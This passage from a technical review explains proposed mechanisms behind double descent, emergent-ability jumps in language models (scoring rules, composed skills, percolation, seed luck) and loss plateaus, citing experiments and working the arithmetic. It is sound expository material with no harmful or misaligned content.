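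Only the seven-layer network showed double descent. For about 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labeled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell even though the network was fitting the wrong labels well, a state known as benign overfitting. The other two networks fitted both kinds of labels equally well by the end but showed no second descent, so fitting the noise is not enough to produce one.

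Kubo and colleagues propose that the network learns to process mislabeled images separately. They compared the hidden layers' average activity for correctly labeled and mislabeled frogs, for example, and found that the two averages became less similar during training, especially in later layers. They also found one unit in the second hidden layer whose activity began to grow at about the time the test loss began to fall, and reached more than ten times the typical level of the other units. They suggest that this unit compresses the input, so that a small part of the network can handle the real classes and the rest can memorize the wrong labels.

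Their comparison weakens this proposal. The five-layer network separated the two kinds of images about as well but had no second descent, and both smaller networks eventually developed units with unusually large activity. So neither change is sufficient by itself, although the timing or the combination might matter. The experiment also did not test whether either change is necessary. Suppressing the large unit from epoch 7,000 onward would test this directly. Another test would be to repeat Heckel and Yilmaz's change of step sizes in the seven-layer network and see whether the separation and the large unit disappear along with the peak.

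### Counting parameters

The peak over model size also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reexamined the 2018 experiments that gave double descent its name, except those with neural networks. They found that in each experiment, the parameter count increased in one way before the peak and in another way after it.

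Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and makes one prediction for each leaf. Curth and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves, until it fitted its training data and further growth wasn't useful. To add more parameters, they then averaged the predictions of several full-sized trees. Test error follows an ordinary U- or L-shaped curve as the trees gain leaves, and it only falls as the number of trees increases. Joined end to end, the two curves look like double descent. When they started adding trees while each tree was still small, the peak moved or vanished.

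In linear regression the change is harder to see, because the experimenter only adds features. But Curth and colleagues prove that beyond p = n, the minimum-norm solution is the same as an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, so the number of fitted coefficients stays at n and extra features only improve the combinations. They varied the number of coefficients separately from the number of features by choosing how many combinations to fit, starting with those that varied most. This let them move the peak away from p = n and even produce several peaks. Some of the models had a second descent without fitting their training data exactly.

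For regression, this doesn't conflict with the variance calculation. The peak comes from fitting combinations that barely vary, and fitting fewer combinations leaves those out. Curth and colleagues have identified a better control parameter for the same mechanism. In trees, the second descent comes from averaging, so trees and regression share a mechanism only if it is described very coarsely.

Curth and colleagues also replace the raw parameter count with an effective one. All of these models predict a new label as a weighted sum of the training labels. If w(x) is the list of weights for a new input x, the effective number of parameters is

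$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average of } |w(x)|^2$$

over new inputs. In the regression above, this is 100 times the noise column when s² = 1. It comes to 102 for 50 features, 9,800 for 98 and only 11 for 1,000, so by this measure the largest model is the simplest of the three. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective count, the double-descent curves folded back into U-shapes. Part of this follows from the definition, because for a fixed set of weights the variance of a prediction is s² times |w(x)|². A model with a high effective count must therefore have a large error from noise. The measure is still useful, since for linear regression anyone can calculate it without knowing a single label.

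They don't claim that this explains the peak in deep networks, where nobody has yet separated two such axes. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found that another measure, effective dimensionality, tracks test performance in deep networks whose training loss is near zero. Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall beyond p = n in linear regression, so it can't explain the second descent there.

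### From examples to features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found a peak in a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each input has 10,000 features, each zero 99.9% of the time. The network compresses the input to as few as two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. The target is the input itself, so there is no label noise.

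A two-dimensional network trained on a small dataset memorized the examples and arranged them as the corners of a regular polygon. When the training set was large, the network represented five of the features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Test loss peaked at intermediate training set sizes. Henighan and colleagues suggest that overfitting, at least in this model, means storing examples, rather than features, in superposition. They attribute the peak, which appeared without label noise, to compression, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without error.

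Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tested two explanations of when the network starts to learn features. The first is that it starts when it runs out of room for examples. Stronger weight decay, which forces the network to keep its weights small, should then make this happen earlier, but changing the weight decay had no such effect. The second is that each feature has to occur several times before the network can tell it apart from the others, so rarer features should require more data. They did, and networks trained on features of very different rarity all started learning them once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

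Jermyn's replication also showed how little can be inferred from the shape of a curve. He found the same three regimes, but his test losses in the middle regime reached about 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the reason for the difference.

### What each explanation predicts

| Candidate mechanism | More label noise | Stronger regularization | More training examples | Slower later layers |
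|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance near the threshold | Higher peak | Lower peak, or none at the best setting | Peak moves to larger models | Peak stays, if training still reaches an exact fit |
| Parts learning at different speeds | Higher peak over time | Early stopping avoids the later rise | Lower peak over time | Peak disappears if speeds match |
| Joined ways of adding parameters | Steeper rise before the switch | Lower effective count | Peak moves if the switch does | No prediction |
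| Examples giving way to features | Not needed for a peak | Lower peak, but features appear at the same dataset size | Features replace examples after about ten occurrences each | No prediction |

In regression, changing the learning rate can't remove the peak at p = n because only one solution fits the data there, regardless of the path training takes. Heckel and Yilmaz removed a peak by changing learning rates, but that peak occurred over training time rather than model size. Repeating their intervention at every network width, and training each network until it fits its data, would show whether the peak over model size behaves differently.

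Label noise is a poor test because nearly all the candidate explanations are consistent with noise raising the peak. Sample size is more informative. In regression, the position of the peak depends on the number of examples and features, while in the superposition model, the shift to representing features also depends on how often each feature occurs. Comparing two datasets of equal size whose features differ in rarity could distinguish these explanations, but this is difficult with ordinary photographs because nobody has a list of their features.

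### Shared timing and a shared cause

In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), de Mello Koch and Ghosh propose that a network first fits its training data quickly and then slowly discards unnecessary detail. They argue that grokking, double descent and the information bottleneck all reflect these two phases.

The information bottleneck is a theory of what a good internal representation T should contain. It should keep information about the label Y while discarding information about the input X, which means minimizing

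$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance. In some experiments, I(T;X) rises early in training and later falls, and the fall is called compression.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh trained a two-layer transformer without weight decay on division modulo 96 and on composing permutations of five objects. On the division task, the network had fitted its training data after about 5,000 steps. Around the same time, the test error began its second descent and the mutual information I(T;X) began to fall. The network generalized at about 100,000 steps, when I(T;X) also settled. On the permutation task, these changes came later but again occurred together.

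This agreement is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks. Grokking is a late rise in test accuracy, and the second descent is a late fall in test error. Here both are measured from the same network's answers to the same questions, so they would change together under almost any theory. Only the mutual information is a separate measurement. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also compare the times for only two tasks, and on a logarithmic axis, where even a twofold difference looks small.

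Compression might cause generalization or result from it, or something else that happens once the training loss is close to zero could cause both. All three possibilities predict the same timing. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead explains grokking and double descent by competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, and a gradual change from one to the other could produce similar timing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to speed up or block compression and see whether the test error changes as well.

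The claim also can't cover double descent in general. In linear regression, the peak appears without any training run. Heckel and Yilmaz's regression does have a training run, but its second descent occurs even though the training error never reaches zero. The two-phase account may still hold for small transformers that learn arithmetic.

### Why scaling studies show no peak

Language models' loss falls smoothly as they grow, even though all these mechanisms can produce a peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that vision transformers' scaling curves generally have no peak either. They suspect that regularization suppresses it. This includes deliberate techniques, such as early stopping, and the regularizing effect of training on small random batches. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) also notes that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced.

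Another likely reason is that language models in scaling studies stay far from the interpolation threshold. The largest Pythia model, for example, has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on 25 tokens per parameter. Language models are also usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have little opportunity to memorize all of it. Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that more complexity helps when a model is well below the threshold, so the curve should fall. In regression, the corresponding condition is that p stays far below n. The noise term is then small, and the features that a larger model adds can reduce the error by more than the noise increases it.

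The transformer architecture doesn't prevent the peak, since Nakkiran and colleagues found one in translation transformers trained for 80,000 steps on fewer than about 200,000 sentence pairs. To test which explanation matters more for language models, a laboratory could train models of increasing size on a small text collection, with and without regularization, repeating the text until the larger models fit it almost exactly. If the published curves are smooth mainly because those models are far from the threshold, the peak should appear in the runs without regularization. If it also appears in the regularized runs, regularization of that strength is not what keeps the published curves smooth.

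## Emergent abilities and the ways a score can jump

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task may stay near zero and then climb steeply. Wei and colleagues (2022) based their claim that some abilities are emergent on this pattern. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, split the claim into two parts, that the jump is sharp and that nobody can predict the model size at which it will happen. They note that such jumps worry people who work on AI safety, since a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

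At least four mechanisms can produce the jump. The scoring rule may turn steady progress into a sudden rise, or the task may need several skills at once. The data may have a structure that a model can learn only past a threshold. Each training run may also succeed or fail by chance, with larger models succeeding more often. Forecasters need to know which mechanism caused the jump. If it was the scoring rule, they can extrapolate a smoother score instead, but that won't help much if success depends on chance.

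### One wrong token

Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and is graded by exact match, which gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its errors are independent, its accuracy is $q^{10}$. Values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 for q give accuracies of 0.001, 0.11, 0.60 and 0.90. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49.

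Schaeffer and his co-authors connect this to model size. The cross-entropy loss on a token is −log q, and they assume that it falls as a power of the number of parameters N. For an answer of L tokens,

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}, \qquad q = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx q^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

where c and a are positive constants. Here is a made-up family of models whose loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size:

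| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance each token is right | Chance all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

A plot of only the last column would stay flat over the first two tenfold increases in scale and then climb steeply, although the loss improves by the same factor at every step.

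A small test set makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with an accuracy of 0.001 will get every question wrong on about nine out of ten 100-question tests. On a 10,000-question test, it will average ten right answers.

Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either the whole answer right or every token wrong, exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy q, and this source of the jump would disappear. The more a model's errors cluster in the same answers, the less of the jump the scoring rule can explain.

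Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score on a question from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

### Scoring the same answers again

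Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly.

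Changing the score is a cleaner removal test than most in deep learning because it leaves the network and its answers exactly as they were. Removing weight decay, for example, can change many other things about a network.

When they also generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula requires. So even the small models had some of the ability.

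The group could not query other model families, so it used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks for language models. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or the multiple-choice rule. The scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice rule, but those jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options.

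With that many tasks, about 40 scoring rules for each and about ten model families, there are close to 90,000 curves to inspect (the paper's figure is nearer a million). Some curves would jump by chance even if every model improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. A transformer that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly with size, but its score jumped when they gave credit only for getting every image in a set right. A convolutional network showed the same effect with handwritten digits.

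These image experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump. Because they are reproductions, they can't show that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model. The evidence for that comes from the GPT-3 and LaMDA results. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

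### Smooth scores can mislead too

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some replies concern the smooth scores themselves.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. If the problem is 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 have the same edit distance from 21, because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer to the right answer. A model can also reduce its edit distance without learning to add. For example, it could get the final digit right by looking only at the final digits of the two numbers, and never learn to carry. A smooth curve for edit distance therefore doesn't show that the ability to add grew smoothly.

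A related problem affects the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues point it out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On a question with four options, the score adds up the squared errors of all four probabilities, and lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

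Another model that has no information about the right answers might always give option A a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.02. It could improve steadily to 0.75 just by learning to spread its probabilities evenly, without learning any answers. The LaMDA result could partly reflect this kind of progress. Testing this would require comparing the smaller models' Brier scores with the 0.75 that uniform guessing gets.

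*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also questions the BIG-Bench analysis. To detect emergence automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total rise in a score by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the cutoff for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points. According to the survey, discontinuities remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from French to English.

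Even a perfect smooth score would leave open how to interpret it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also concerns what a score means for mastery of a task, as well as its mathematical form. The smooth score is usually better for forecasting. But a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic may care more about exact match, and for that purpose the jump is real.

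### Several skills at once

A score can also jump because the task is made up of several parts. A model can't do the task until it can do each part, so improvements in the parts multiply. Lubana and colleagues credit this explanation to Okawa and colleagues and to Arora and Goyal, among others.

The arithmetic looks like that of exact match, but the factors are skills rather than tokens. Suppose a question has a one-token answer that depends on five steps, and the model gets each step right with probability $s$. The probability of getting all five right is $s^5$, which rises from 0.03 when $s$ is 0.5 to 0.77 when $s$ is 0.95. Scoring each token separately can't smooth out this rise, because the answer has only one token.

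Guessing can make the bend survive even in the loss. If the question has four options and a model that fails any step guesses at random, its chance of being right is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}s^5$$

For s = 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, this comes to 0.25, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.83. The corresponding losses are 1.38, 1.30, 0.70 and 0.19. So the loss also stays near its chance level of 1.39 and then drops, even though every skill improves steadily.

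A researcher can test this explanation without fitting any parameters. If it is right, multiplying the separately measured scores for each skill should give the score on the whole task. Supplying one of the intermediate results in the question should also move the jump to smaller models. Neither should happen if the jump came only from the scoring rule and the answer had only one token.

Multiple-choice exams offer some evidence that performance depends on at least two component skills. To do well on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, history and law, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump in scores to learning the format. In one of the paper's experiments, many models scored close to 0%, far below the 25%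 expected from guessing, because they weren't producing valid answers.

However, the format can't fully explain the jump in every model. Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose steadily from the start in models whose MMLU scores were still flat. They suspect that MMLU scores jump because the test is harder and requires broader knowledge.

### When scattered facts join up

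The percolation model gives a different reason for a threshold. Percolation theory studies when randomly placed links join many separate points into one large cluster. Lubana and colleagues applied it to learning which words can go together.

Suppose a model has read that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic, that a lawyer can walk and that a telephone can ring. It has never read about a stoic lawyer. But lawyers share a property with men, and men can be stoic, so it could reasonably infer that lawyers can be too. Put the facts in a table D, with rows for man, lawyer and telephone and columns for walk, stoic and ring. Multiplying by $DD^{\top}$ follows the links one step further:

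$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad DD^{\top}D=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for a stoic lawyer changed from 0 to 1 because a path runs from lawyer to walk to man to stoic. The entry for a walking telephone stays 0 however many times the multiplication is repeated, because no path connects telephone to walk.

With only a few facts, most of these clusters are tiny and support few inferences. Let |E| be the number of entities, such as man or lawyer, |K| the number of properties, and p the chance that the model has seen a given pair. Each entity then has about p|K| links, and each of those properties leads on to about p|E| entities. A cluster keeps growing if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1, so the threshold is

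$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}}$$

There are |E||K| possible pairs, so the model needs training on about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ of them. With 100 entities and 400 properties, that is 200 of 40,000 pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the threshold to 400 pairs.

Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to p − p_c. The theory therefore predicts a bend from flat to rising rather than a sudden jump, and the bend should also appear under continuous scores.

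Lubana and colleagues looked for emergent abilities in a small transformer that learned an artificial language. The language had a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten non-overlapping classes. The transformer was trained on new sentences at every step, so they treated training time as a measure of the amount of data. After about 100 steps, it produced grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, it went abruptly from never to always combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly.

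The transformer was slower to learn which descriptions suited which entities. Its score stayed slightly above 10%, chance level for ten classes, until the curve bent upward at roughly 10,000 steps, and it eventually reached 30–35%. By their estimate, memorized pairs could account for at most 20%, so the transformer must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

They then varied the number of properties. The bend moved in proportion to $\sqrt{|K|}$, as the theory predicts, both in the descriptive score and in the average probability that the transformer gave to valid descriptions. This is much better evidence than a matching curve, since few rival theories would imply that exponent. Still, the result confirms only how the threshold moves, not the number of steps at which it should occur.

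The theory did worse on unscrambling, where the transformer had to put shuffled words back in order. The curve for that task also bent, but the position of the bend scaled as $|K|^{1.5}$, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when the number of entities doubled. Lubana and colleagues can't explain either exponent, though they suspect that the transformer also had to learn other mechanisms. The theory therefore fails on the task with the clearest counterpart in large language models, where Wei and colleagues had reported a jump in unscrambling.

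The experiment also varied data within a training run, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. To apply the explanation to their results, a theorist would have to show that a larger model picks up more usable links from the same text.

Lubana and colleagues propose a stricter definition of emergence, which requires that performance on several tasks improve at once, as the model learns some structure that all of them depend on. A jump that exists only under one scoring rule would not count.

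### Luck between training runs

Most published scaling curves have one training run at each model size. Zhao and Qin's group instead trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, 200 models at each size practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints marking each digit's position, which makes the task easier for a transformer.

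At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who did only one run at each size would probably have seen a jump too.

Suppose a run scores 90% if it succeeds and 0% if it fails, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average score climbs in equal steps from 18% to 72%. With one run at each size, the chance of a single clean jump from 0% to 90% is 54%, and the chance that the score falls at some point as the models grow is 39%. Zhao, Qin and colleagues think this could explain why some published scaling curves go up and down.

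The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring does not explain them.

There was also a real threshold, since no model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, could add the longer numbers reliably. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models passed this minimum, but most runs failed until the models were much larger. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might therefore greatly overestimate how large a model needs to be.

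Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the group took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters, and gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every version scored about 25% or higher. A model three times the size was already consistent at 10%.

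The split remained in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). But even the successful versions often scored close to chance. Much of the difference therefore reflects whether a model learned to answer in the right format rather than whether it knew the answers. The experiment also doesn't show how much a large model's results would vary if someone trained it from scratch.

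Researchers trained small language models from scratch on English question formation. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. Some models learned this rule, and others learned to move whichever auxiliary came first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and scored 0%, while most scored 100%.

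### Equal loss and unequal scores

The four mechanisms imply different results when researchers change the score, the test set, the seed or the basis on which they compare models:

| Source of the jump | Probability of the right answer | Larger test set | Many random seeds | Models with equal pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Smooth for each token | Reveals steady progress in small models | One cluster | Similar scores and no bend in token probabilities |
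| Several skills | Can bend, especially if models can guess | May reveal scores slightly above chance | One cluster, if all runs learn the skills | Similar scores, if loss reflects the skills |
| Percolation | Bends at the threshold | Below the threshold, reveals only memorized pairs | Similar threshold in every run | Similar scores on the same data, but the threshold moves if the data's structure changes |
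| Luck between runs | Two clusters | Two clusters remain | Two clusters | Scores can differ widely |

Du and colleagues compared models at equal pre-training loss, which is the loss on the general text a model first learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text, tokenizer and architecture.

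On each of the 12 tests, models of different sizes got nearly the same score when they had the same loss. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

If an ability appears when the loss falls below a threshold η, and the loss follows a power law in model size, the ability appears at

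$$N_* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. Here $L_\infty$ is the floor of the loss, α is the scaling exponent, and $N_0$ is a constant that depends on how the models were trained. Better data or longer training can therefore let a smaller model cross the threshold. This fits the observation that LLaMA-13B outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU. It might also explain why LaMDA needed more parameters than GPT-3 before its arithmetic improved, but nobody can check this from the published losses alone, because losses from different texts and tokenizers aren't comparable.

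Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave the correct option as well as by accuracy. Both measures stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. Scoring by accuracy therefore did not create the bend on these two tests. The scores rose gradually after the bend, though, so "jump" is a rather strong word.

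The loss threshold describes when the ability appears but doesn't identify a cause. The threshold could arise because the task requires several skills whose success rates multiply, or because of percolation. If percolation were responsible, changing the number of distinct facts in the training text should move the threshold predictably. Du and colleagues didn't test this, since they used the same text for all their models.

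Du and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with luck between runs. In the Qwen experiment, the training losses of the 80 versions formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU were split. Models with nearly the same loss on general text could therefore have very different abilities. Du and colleagues might not have noticed such a split, because only their three large models got past the threshold and the smaller ones all stayed at chance on MMLU. But those three models differed in size and still began to improve at the same loss, which would be a strange coincidence if luck had decided the timing. Luck may matter most when a model sees barely enough examples of a task, as in the Qwen experiment. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, each time past a loss of 2.2, would show whether luck matters in ordinary training too.

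### Abilities that still jump

In published tests, the abilities that change abruptly under a continuous score are mostly narrow, though *Agentic Large Language Models* still lists skills as broad as multi-step reasoning and specialized coding as emergent. The performance curves for MMLU and C-Eval bend at a particular loss. Training runs split into those that succeed and those that fail at adding or counting beyond the lengths seen in training, at forming English questions, and at relearning the MMLU format. The GPT-3 models' arithmetic, one of the original examples of emergence, does not jump when scored by edit distance, although that measure can hide a failure to learn carrying.

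Some counts overstate how many abilities remain emergent. Schaeffer's group found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two particular scoring rules. Zhao and colleagues cite this work for the claim that the other 8% remain emergent. Those abilities appeared under other scoring rules, some of which may also be sharp, so they have not necessarily survived a change to a continuous score.

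*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganization inside the model. The result counts against the change being a scoring artifact. But measures of the same text are likely to change together whatever the cause, and these measures don't show that the model became able to do any particular task.

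The cause of the rise in GSM8K scores is still unresolved. Scores on its word problems begin to rise at the same loss as MMLU scores, which suggests a common cause. The multiple-choice format can't be that cause, because GSM8K asks for a written answer. But Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the flat part of the curve could hide steady progress on the individual steps.

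## Loss plateaus and the ways training can stall

A sharp scoring rule can make a task score jump, but it can't explain a loss plateau, because the loss is continuous. Training and test loss stall and later drop together during a plateau, unlike in grokking.

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms for loss plateaus. A network's output may depend on products of weights that all start small, or its hidden units may all compute the same thing. Its weights may be improving without yet affecting the loss. In a transformer, several components may be useless until all of them work, or the gradient may be weakest where attention most needs correcting.

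### Two layers of small weights

Deep linear networks give the cleanest example. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output, and no nonlinearity. If a is the weight into the hidden unit and b the weight out of it, the output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx and x² averages 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and with very small steps gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

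$$T\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad T\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

where T, the time constant of learning, is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight, so if both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

$$T\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Saxe and colleagues solved this equation. From a starting value u₀, the product grows as

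$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T}-1+s/u_0}$$

and reaches half of its final value s after about (T/2s) ln(s/u₀). With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, the solution gives these values:

| Time | Product u | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 3T | 0.0004 | 1.00 |
| 5T | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 6T | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 7T | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 8T | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Between 0 and 3T the product grows 400-fold, but the loss hardly changes because u is still tiny compared with s.

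Shrinking u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the wait from about 3.5T to 6.9T. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 2.2T in both cases. The starting weights therefore affect how long the plateau lasts but not how fast the loss then drops.

For a dataset with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between them into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength s. For convenient starting weights, the modes don't interact, and each follows the curve above. Two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at 0.000001, are half learned at 2.5T and 6.9T, so the loss has a second plateau between two drops. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a version of this pattern of plateaus and drops. Each plateau occurs near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some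 direction. The network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size, then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on that size.

According to the equations, fixing b at its final value, √s, would remove the plateau, because a would then approach its target exponentially from the start. A network with only one layer of weights also learns this way.

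Adding a third layer makes the plateau's length much more sensitive to the size of the starting weights. With three layers, each weight's rate of change contains the product of the other two, and the plateau lasts about T/(sw₀), where w₀ is the starting size of each weight. Making the starting weights ten times smaller therefore makes the plateau ten times longer, whereas in the two-layer network it adds only 2.3T/s.

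Saxe and colleagues tested the idea by raising the initial strengths. They trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits, and then to classify the digits. The first task left the strengths of the network's modes near 1. The network learned to classify faster than one that started with small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first task. Their solution also fitted a nonlinear network, which they explain by its use of the tanh function. Tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, so the solution should hold early in training and become inaccurate as the weights grow.

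### Hidden units that stay alike

In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla solved a nonlinear model whose plateau has a different source, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design. Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs, and training changes only the weights into the student's hidden units.

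With three hidden units in each network, the student quickly reaches a state in which all its units are nearly the same, each resembling an average of the teacher's three units. The error settles at about 0.02. It can fall further only if each student unit specializes in one teacher unit, but units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical. The student's units can separate only because random initialization left small differences between them. These differences grow exponentially until the units specialize and the error drops.

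This wait also grows logarithmically as the initial differences shrink, so making them 1,000 times smaller adds about 6.9 time constants. We therefore can't use a logarithmic relation between the plateau's length and the size of the starting weights to distinguish this mechanism from multiplication across two layers.

Other comparisons can distinguish plateaus caused by small weights from those caused by symmetry between hidden units. A linear network can plateau with a single hidden unit, which has no other unit to resemble. Giving one layer of a two-layer linear network the right weights removes its plateau, but Saad and Solla's student plateaus even though its output weights are right from the start. The student's weights also aren't small on the plateau. An experimenter could test the cause by starting a network with hidden units whose weights are large but nearly identical. The plateau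 should disappear if small weights cause it and remain if symmetry does.

In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), when the student network had more hidden units than its teacher, plateau length was proportional to the number of student units unless the learning rate was rescaled to compensate. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that plateaus last longer when the teacher's hidden units are similar to one another, because the units are then harder to distinguish.

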